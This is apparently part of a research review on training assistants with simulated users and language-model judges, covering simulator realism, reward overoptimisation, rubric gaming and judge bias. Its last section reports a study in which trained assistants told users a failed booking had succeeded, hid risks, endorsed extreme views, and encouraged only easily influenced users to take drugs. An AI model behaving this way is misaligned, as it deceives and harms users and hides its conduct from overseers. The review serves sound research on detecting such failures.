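An assistant trained with a simulated user learns whatever raises its score with that user. If the simulated user states all its requirements at the start, for example, the assistant gains nothing by asking questions. Its score can therefore rise a lot without the assistant becoming more useful to people who leave requirements out.

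### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini as a prompted simulator. They wanted an assistant that asks useful questions. Training on single answers discourages this, because a question looks less helpful than a finished draft. Their method scores each answer by simulating what happens next:

reward = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

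The average is over simulated continuations of the conversation. The measure of task success depends on the job; for coding, it is whether the final code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead balanced results and computation well.

In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama immediately wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM asked about the details first. A judge that rated only the immediate response scored Llama's function higher, but the look-ahead reward was much higher for CollabLLM's questions because they led to code that worked.

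Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each write a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original Llama, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People who used it took 10.4% less time than those with the original model, and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one, which asked many unnecessary questions.

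CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

This is good evidence that training with a prompted simulator can produce an assistant people like better. However, Wu and colleagues used only one simulator, so we can't tell from their study whether a more realistic one would have worked better.

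### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user, and kept the judges, scoring instructions and training method the same. Each run used about 100,000 simulated conversations and took three days on eight graphics processors.

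The main comparison had four simulated users, all built on the same 14-billion-weight model:

- a basic prompted simulator, which followed CollabLLM's instructions for playing a user and made up its own opening message
- a prompted simulator that started from a real WildChat user's opening message and made up the rest
- a prompted simulator that also started from a real opening, but had a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing
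- a fine-tuned simulator, which started from a real opening and had learned to write the later messages from 268,636 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did.

In the human study, 283 people recruited through Prolific worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw answers from two assistants side by side, chose one and explained why. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices per pair. A tie counted as half a win.

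| Assistant | Compared with | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic prompted simulator | Original assistant | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Original assistant | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Trained with the basic prompted simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the basic prompted simulator made no detectable difference to people, while training with the fine-tuned one produced a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the writing of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and natural, though some found it too long. They liked the other assistant's complete drafts but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

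The first result seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study, since Suh and colleagues gave their simulator the same instructions. But Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant on specific tasks, including document writing, and rewarded success at the task itself. Any of these differences could explain why their assistant improved more.

The human study probably also overstates the benefit of fine-tuning the simulator. The fine-tuned simulator, unlike the basic one, began with real opening messages, which may account for some of its advantage. People didn't try the assistants trained with the two stronger prompted simulators, which would have been a harder comparison.

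The study also can't show which assistant would have produced the better finished document, because each conversation continued from the chosen answer. If one assistant asked a good question and the participant chose that answer, both assistants could use the participant's reply.

### Results on WildBench

Suh and colleagues tested the other assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat that they kept out of training. The assistant reads a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next answer. Each conversation has its own checklist, averaging 11.4 questions, such as whether every tweet is within the requested length. Three language models decide by majority vote whether the answer satisfies each item. These models differed from the training judges, which makes it harder for an assistant to score well just because it was trained to satisfy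 a particular judge.

The win rates in the table are against the original assistant. An assistant wins a conversation if it satisfies more of the checklist.

| How the assistant was trained | Checklist satisfied (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 51.1 | – |
| Basic prompted simulator, 14B | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Prompted, real openings, 14B | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| Prompted, real openings and varied manner, 14B | 57.7 | 61.3 |
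| The same, with the newer Qwen3-32B | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 60.7 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32B | 64.8 | 75.0 |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0 | 67.9 |

Real opening messages and varied manners both helped, but the fine-tuned simulator still produced the best assistant among those of the same size. In a direct comparison, that assistant beat the one trained with the best 14-billion-weight prompted simulator 58.5% of the time.

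A larger model improved the fine-tuned simulator more than the prompted one. The assistant trained with the 32-billion-weight fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion-weight version 56.8% of the time, probably because larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages better. For prompted simulators in the Qwen3 family, the same increase in size produced a win rate of 53.3%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so any benefit was small. Suh and colleagues conclude that larger prompted simulators didn't help, which is slightly too strong. They suggest that a more capable model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

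The benefit of the fine-tuned simulator also depended on the task. Compared with the basic prompted simulator, it raised checklist satisfaction by 12.9 points on creative writing, 11.8 on role-playing and 10.2 on editing, but made no significant difference on maths or coding. This makes sense, since practice at talking to users doesn't teach a small model to solve equations. A developer whose assistant mostly writes code would have much less reason to train it this way, at least if the reward is a general helpfulness score.

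The last row of the table weakens the case for simulation. Suh and colleagues trained that assistant without a simulated user. They gave it real conversations from the logs, had it write the next answer, and scored that answer with the same judges. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the 14-billion-weight fine-tuned simulator, which beat it only 50.7% of the time. WildBench favours this method because it also scores a single answer to a real conversation, with no credit for asking a question that would help later. But people never compared these two assistants, so it isn't known whether simulating the rest of the conversation was worth the expense.

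### Testing with other simulated users

An assistant that scores well with the simulated user it trained with may just have learned that user's habits. To check, Suh and colleagues had each assistant talk to other simulated users. In the table, each row is a simulated user in the test and each column is an assistant, named after the simulated user it trained with. The two judges used in training gave the scores, which range from 0 to 100.

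| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Basic prompted | Prompted, real openings | Prompted, varied manner | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, varied manner | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

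The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 88.5 when tested with that same simulator, almost the same as the best assistant. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored 72.9, while the best assistant scored 82.5. A developer who tested it only with the simulator used in training would have missed this weakness.

The scores of 88.5 and 72.9 come from conversations with different simulated users, so the drop between them doesn't measure the weakness. The fine-tuned simulator withholds information and writes ambiguous messages, so every assistant scores lower with it. The original assistant, which hadn't trained with either simulator, fell from 68.5 to 60.9. Only scores within a row are comparable, because they come from conversations with the same simulated user.

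The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator came first in every row, including the last, where the simulated user had learned from people talking to newer OpenAI models. Its lead over the assistant trained with prompted users and real openings grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, but stayed about the same when the prompted simulator was the user.

This kind of test is much cheaper than a study with people, and it correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. But it can't detect an assistant that has learned to please the judges, because the same judges score every row. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 12 points higher than the original assistant, yet people showed no preference between them. The human study covered only writing, which may explain part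 of this discrepancy, but developers still have reason to doubt the size of such gains.

Later work has used stronger prompted simulators and found similar results. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight simulator on human conversations and on people's own reports of what they were thinking as they chatted. They also rewarded it for 13 awkward habits, such as adding requirements late or refusing to answer a clarifying question. They then trained one assistant with this simulator and another with a prompted GPT-5.5, a far more capable model, and tested both with nine other simulated users. The assistant trained with the smaller simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for the other assistant.

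One likely reason is that prompted users make tasks too easy. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 handle the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, and it completed 82% to 84% of them when leading assistant models played the customer. They report a 63.6% success rate with real people. But the earlier τ-bench study reported the same rate for GPT-5.2, so some of the gap may come from comparing two different assistants.

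Training an assistant with simulated users who leave out information can also help it serve users who don't. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter assistant trained this way succeeded on 84.1% of tasks with users who gave all the information, compared with 82.3% for an assistant trained by the same method with users of that kind. The test varied how much one kind of simulated user revealed, and didn't include people who naturally leave things out.

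### Using the simulated user's own ratings

Suh and colleagues needed two large judges to score every conversation, which added a lot to the cost. The simulators with hidden evaluations already rate each answer before replying to it, so they could replace the judges. Naous and colleagues tested this by training an assistant with 1.5 billion weights in three-turn conversations. They rewarded it with either the average of the simulated user's ratings or the average score from an external judge, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the assistant's answers against the WildBench checklists.

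| 4B simulated user | Source of reward | Checklist satisfied (%) | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8 | – |
| Prompted | External judge | 39.8 | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Own ratings | 40.5 | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | External judge | 40.6 | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | External judge | 41.1 | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned with evaluations | Own ratings | 41.4 | 2.45 |

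Using the last simulator's own ratings worked as well as using the external judge and cut the computation by more than half. That saving is the main result. The difference between 41.4% and 41.1% is too small to mean anything, because each figure varied by more than half a point when the researchers sampled new answers from the same trained assistant. Repeating the training would probably add more variation.

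The results are much less clear about whether the simulated user needs to be realistic. Even the worst of the five trained assistants gained 11 points, and the best finished less than two points ahead of it. In Suh and colleagues' experiments with assistants of the same size, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator finished about five points ahead of the one trained with prompted users and real openings. The newer study's smaller simulators and shorter conversations may have reduced the difference.

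A small external judge is a poor alternative. When Naous and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one, the assistant trained with the evaluating simulator reached only 34.8%. But the prompted simulator's own ratings worked nearly as well as the fine-tuned simulator's, so a simulator's ability to give useful rewards can't come mainly from training on users' reactions.

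No people rated these assistants. Gemini scored the final test and also wrote the evaluations used to train the fine-tuned simulators, so their small advantage could reflect Gemini's preferences. The experiment shows that an inexpensive reward from a simulated user can improve checklist scores, but not that it made the assistant more satisfying to use.

Phan and colleagues found another use for the simulated user's hidden thoughts. After each conversation, a separate model reads them along with the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the assistant could have answered better. Training gives extra weight to the words that the assistant would have been more likely to use if it had been given the note. This raised the average score with the nine unfamiliar simulated users from 29.5 to 31.1. The assistant doesn't receive these notes when real people use it.

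### When the assistant changes, its users change too

A simulated user is trained on logs of people talking to a particular assistant. As training changes the assistant, its answers become less like those in the logs, and the simulated user has to extrapolate how people would react to them. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulated user may then write unrealistic messages, which the assistant can learn to exploit.

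In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned from simulated users which questions to ask, and what it learned also helped with real participants. But the participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, which the simple model of impatience behind the simulated users didn't predict. The researchers suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have conveyed enough. If so, better questions make people stop sooner, and a simulated user with fixed patience won't reproduce this.

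Measuring how closely a simulator's messages resemble real ones isn't enough to tell whether training with it will produce a good assistant. Suh and colleagues compared nine such measures with the WildBench results. Simulators that matched people's message lengths and stopped at the right time tended to produce better assistants, but matching people's capitalisation or average word length made no apparent difference. A developer therefore has to train an assistant with the simulator and test that assistant, preferably with people.

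The tests with people have been small so far. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 36 participants held 239 customer-service chats with two assistants, one trained with more realistic personas and one with an ordinary simulator. With about 120 chats per assistant, a difference in success rate of less than 13 points could easily be due to chance.

The assistants have been small too. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, Naous and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion, and CollabLLM had 8 billion. The leading assistants of late 2026 are far more capable and already write well, so they may gain less from training with simulated users. But they could also be better at learning a simulated user's quirks. The experiments with people mostly tested writing in English, where the WildBench results suggest the gains are largest.

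Suh and colleagues propose two ways to keep the simulated user realistic as the assistant changes. A developer can start each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulate only a turn or two, so the simulator's errors have less time to build up. But the assistant then has little chance to learn that a question asked now may save the user trouble five turns later. A developer can also release the improved assistant to some real users and retrain the simulator on their conversations. This brings back some of the cost and delay that simulation was meant to avoid, though it might be needed only occasionally.

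## What happens to quality when a model is optimised against an automated judge?

Even when the simulated user is realistic, an assistant can learn the wrong behaviour from the judge that scores the conversation. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the judge overrates them. If training continues for long enough, it can lead to overoptimisation, where overrated answers replace good ones and the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

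A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether quality will fall when a model is optimised against that judge. Answers that the judge badly overrates may be too rare before training to affect its accuracy much, but training makes them common.

### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n answers to the same request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

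Suppose the real quality of an assistant's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the judge scores 99% of them exactly right. The other 1% are padded answers several pages long, which people would rate 2 but the judge rates 10. The table shows the average result as the assistant writes more answers.

| Answers to choose from | Judge's score for the chosen answer | Its real quality |
|---|---|---|
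| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With ten answers, usually none is padded, and the developer gets the best of ten ordinary answers. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one is padded, and the judge always rates a padded answer highest. The judge is still as accurate as before on a randomly chosen answer, but the developer now uses only the answer it rates highest.

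Real judges also make many small errors, which remove much of the benefit of picking the best of several answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 requests from Arena. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of this came from requests on which all four answers were good or all four were bad. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

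Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same request. If four answers have real qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the developer picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. In a separate test on pairs, having GPT-5 compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%.

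Small random errors don't normally make quality fall, however. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then each extra point of score brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of real quality. When the two variances are equal, half of every extra point is real, so a higher score still means a better answer. For quality to fall, the judge has to be worse at scoring unusual answers than ordinary ones, as it was with the padded answers.

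### The rise and fall of real quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how real quality changes as optimisation continues. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised an assistant against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but those from the gold model rose at first and then fell.

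To measure how far optimisation had moved the assistant from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

Here y is an answer written by the new assistant, and P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and original assistants give it. The KL divergence is zero if the two assistants give the same probabilities to all answers. It is 4 if the new assistant's answers are typically about 55 times as probable as they were under the original. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100 answers.

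With the distance d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original assistant, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a reflects how much optimisation improves real quality at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo that improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

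For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero when log d = 1.5. Quality therefore peaks at a distance of about 4.5, with a gain of 1.8. By a distance of 8 the gain has shrunk to 1.3, and at about 12.2, where log d = 2.5, it is zero. Beyond that point the assistant is worse than before training. A developer with only the reward model's scores would see steady improvement throughout.

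Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both allowed higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

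The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it only approximates human judgment, so it can't show where quality would peak for people. The assistants were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for assistants that can.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of human data. In a simplified mathematical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

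√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original assistant can't bring any more real improvement. The formula also fitted experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that more data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

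### Checklists and judges that reason

Developers of leading models increasingly use language models as judges in training. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers during training using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Kimi K3's judge writes a rubric and ranks the answers in a tournament. People can read a rubric to see what is rewarded, but the model being trained can still learn to earn more reward from the judge without giving better answers.

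Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-weight assistant on medical questions with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the assistant's answers to a separate set of questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

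A stronger training judge reduces this problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same assistant with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

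Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the assistant trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of requests. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained assistant's answers had become about one point more complete, but nearly one point less accurate and three points less concise. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could go wrong.

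Judges that reason before scoring can still reward answers without useful content. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Every assistant trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up overoptimised, although larger judges delayed the decline. With judges that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold scores kept rising to the end of training, but many of the high scores went to answers without useful content. Such answers also did well with a different judge on a public benchmark, even after a correction for style.

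These results also show that a judge's agreement with a reference can be a poor guide to its value in training. Two of the reasoning judges, each with 4 billion weights, scored 86 and 85 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement. Of the two, only the judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced rising gold scores. It may also have picked up more of the gold judge's blind spots, so that the same flawed answers scored well with both.

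### Biases that training amplifies

A judge's bias towards long answers slightly distorts an ordinary comparison, but training against that judge rewards the assistant for writing ever longer answers. Gao and colleagues report that optimised models sometimes wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. If longer answers are usually better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where people stop finding it useful.

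Evaluations usually correct for length by reporting a length-controlled win rate. A statistical model predicts each verdict from the identity of the assistants and the difference in length, then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose a new assistant wins 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5 in Bradley-Terry scores, and writes 100 words more than the old one. If 100 extra words account for a gap of 0.5 in the fitted model, the length-controlled win rate is 50%, meaning the new assistant's advantage came from its length. This correction can be unfair if the extra words contained something people wanted.

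Correcting for length during training is less effective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in quality with methods that train an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that the assistant can still exploit any error unrelated to length.

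Formatting can be exploited in a similar way. Yang and colleagues give the example of a rubric that rewards "well-organized" answers. An assistant can satisfy this criterion, which appears in many rubrics, by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. To keep any single trick from always working, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Leaving out half raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. But quality still declined, and on science the assistant lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when it trained on the full rubrics.

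The evidence about confident tone is less direct. The assistants that Mahmoud and colleagues trained made more factual claims as training went on, and more of those claims were wrong. A judge that checks whether a fact is mentioned, but not whether it is true, gives no reward for admitting doubt. An obvious remedy is to give more weight to criteria that penalise false or overconfident statements, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

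Judges also tend to favour text from their own family of models, but this is hard to measure because a family's answers may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families compare answers from all four. Comparing how each judge treated its own family's answers and the others' made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers, and found that all four families favoured their own by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

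The average advantage of 6.7 points is enough to change a ranking, since it was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses length-controlled win rates. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, because judges favoured text they found easier to predict. The four model families in this test are from 2024, and the bias isn't universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while some older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

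Concealing which model wrote each answer does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that it removed only about 8% of the bias in a test on medical answers, which makes sense if judges respond to familiar text rather than names. A panel with equal numbers of judges from each family works better for comparing assistants from those families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the makeup of their panel altered 18.5% of its verdicts. In training, a developer can avoid using a judge from the assistant's own family, but not with DeepSeek-V4's method, where the assistant is also the judge.

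### Testing with a different judge

Using one judge for training and another for testing can reveal overoptimisation that the training score doesn't show. Yang and colleagues found the turning point at step 240 this way, and a developer could have stopped training there. Suh and colleagues also used separate test judges, tried unfamiliar simulated users and asked people.

A separate judge can't detect errors that it shares with the training judge. The two may come from the same model family, have learned from similar text, or use the same rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, three strong judges rated the trained assistant favourably when they used the rubric, and the decline in quality appeared only when the same judges rated it without the rubric. The separate judge should therefore have different instructions as well as a different model.

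A separate judge also becomes less reliable as a test when a developer uses it repeatedly. Keeping the highest-scoring of 50 versions of an assistant is best-of-50 selection, which favours versions that the test judge overrates.

### Several judges at once

Another defence is to train with the average score of several judges, so that an answer has to fool most of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for reward models. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If each of J judges has errors of the same size and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel is worth

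J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per question. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes barely helped.

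Those 51 questions matter more than the other 949 during training, because an answer that every judge rates too highly gets a high average score. The developer can't detect such an answer by looking for disagreement between the judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge rates long answers one point too high. Accurate judges would give the same scores if long answers really were one point better, so telling the two situations apart requires outside evidence about quality. This limits methods such as the one in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which builds disagreement between judges into the training reward.

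Averaging judges' scores removes some errors that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose the best of 32 answers to school mathematics questions. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge typically did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the simple average.

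### Limiting the distance

Developers often try to keep the assistant close to its starting point with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the KL divergence grows. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping training early. It kept the assistant from moving too far, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation against judges that don't reason.

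The right limit is also hard to find without knowing real quality. Aouad and colleagues show that it should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the exact value depends on how well those comparisons carry over to other requests. Distance measures only how much the assistant has changed, so a small change can exploit a serious error in the judge while a large change in wording may do no harm.

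Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a second judge. They have the assistant write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the assistant learns to do what the rubric describes. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. But the panel used the same rubrics, so this result can't show whether the rubrics reward bad answers.

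### Retraining the judge

As the assistant changes, a developer can collect people's judgments of its latest answers, retrain the judge on them, and continue. This teaches the judge about the answers that the assistant has learned to exploit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

provided that the distances add up and that a and b stay the same in every round. In the earlier example, a single run to a distance of 12.2 brought no gain at all. With four rounds, each covers a distance of about 3, well before the peak at 4.5, and adds 1.7. The total gain is about 6.8.

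Real gains are likely to be smaller. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining with AlpacaFarm and found that overoptimisation became less severe over the rounds, but each round helped less than the one before. If the assistant had become overoptimised early on, training it further often failed to repair the damage. Restarting from the original model each time was more reliable, though somewhat less flexible.

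Rewording a judge's prompt takes fewer resources than retraining, but the judge may still not match human judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a process that tuned a judge on ten examples and fitted it to those ten rather than to human judgment in general. The researchers also revised a judge of code quality six times and compared it with experts' ratings of 54 projects. The only revision that clearly improved the judge kept the criteria the same and made it write its reasons before its score. Even then, the judge matched the experts exactly on only 52% of the projects.

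Whether retraining the judge helps also depends on where the new labels come from. If another language model supplies them, the judge can inherit that model's errors, and the assistant can learn to exploit them in the next round.

### Checking with people

Fresh human judgments of the assistant's latest answers are the most direct way to find errors that all the judges share. But a random sample of those answers can easily miss rare failures. If 1% of answers are seriously overrated, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A developer can improve the odds by also having people judge some of the highest-scoring answers, where overrated ones are most likely to be. The developer should leave these extra judgments out when correcting the win rate, because they don't come from a random sample.

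Human raters can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues point out that raters may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and an assistant trained on such choices can learn to flatter or mislead. A long medical answer with several false claims may look thorough to a hurried rater as well as to an automated judge, so raters need enough time and knowledge to check the facts.

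## Can a model learn to mislead the users it is trained to please?

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can deduct the cost of a home office from their taxes. The assistant wrongly says yes, the person is pleased, and eight months later the tax office sends a penalty. A simulated user that rated this answer 5 out of 5 would have correctly predicted the person's initial reaction, and training the assistant on such ratings would make answers like this more common.

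Simulated users can also predict approval wrongly, for example by rating assistants more generously than people do. Better data can correct that error, but it can't help when people approve of answers that are bad for them, because a more accurate simulated user will reward those answers more reliably. In most cases of overoptimisation, people can see that the automated judge has overrated an answer, but the person in the tax example overrates it too, at least until they receive the penalty.

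### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The assistant was initially Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each training round, it held conversations of one or two turns, covering four situations.

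| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in | Encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about an error | Say the booking had succeeded |
| Asking whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, which the simulation made a good experience | Leave out the risks |
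| Asking about a political issue | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights.

The booking example would probably work on real customers, who can't see the tool's error message and would be happy with a confirmation until they discovered the problem at the airport. The therapy example is less plausible, because many people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users and a minority who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the assistant learned to encourage them to take drugs and behaved well with everyone else. The same happened when the descriptions of these users did not call them gullible.

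Training finds such a small group because giving its members harmful answers slightly raises the overall approval rate. Suppose 2% of users are easily influenced, and 30% of them give a thumbs up to a responsible answer and 90% to a harmful one. Among ordinary users, 80% give a thumbs up to the responsible answer and 20% to the harmful one. An assistant that is responsible with everyone then gets a thumbs up 79.0% of the time, and one that is harmful with everyone gets 21.4%. An assistant that is harmful only with the easily influenced users gets 80.2%, so training favours it, but a developer would see the approval rate rise by only about one point.

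Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, didn't reveal the problem either. Scores often barely changed after training, and didn't change at all when 2% of users were easily influenced.

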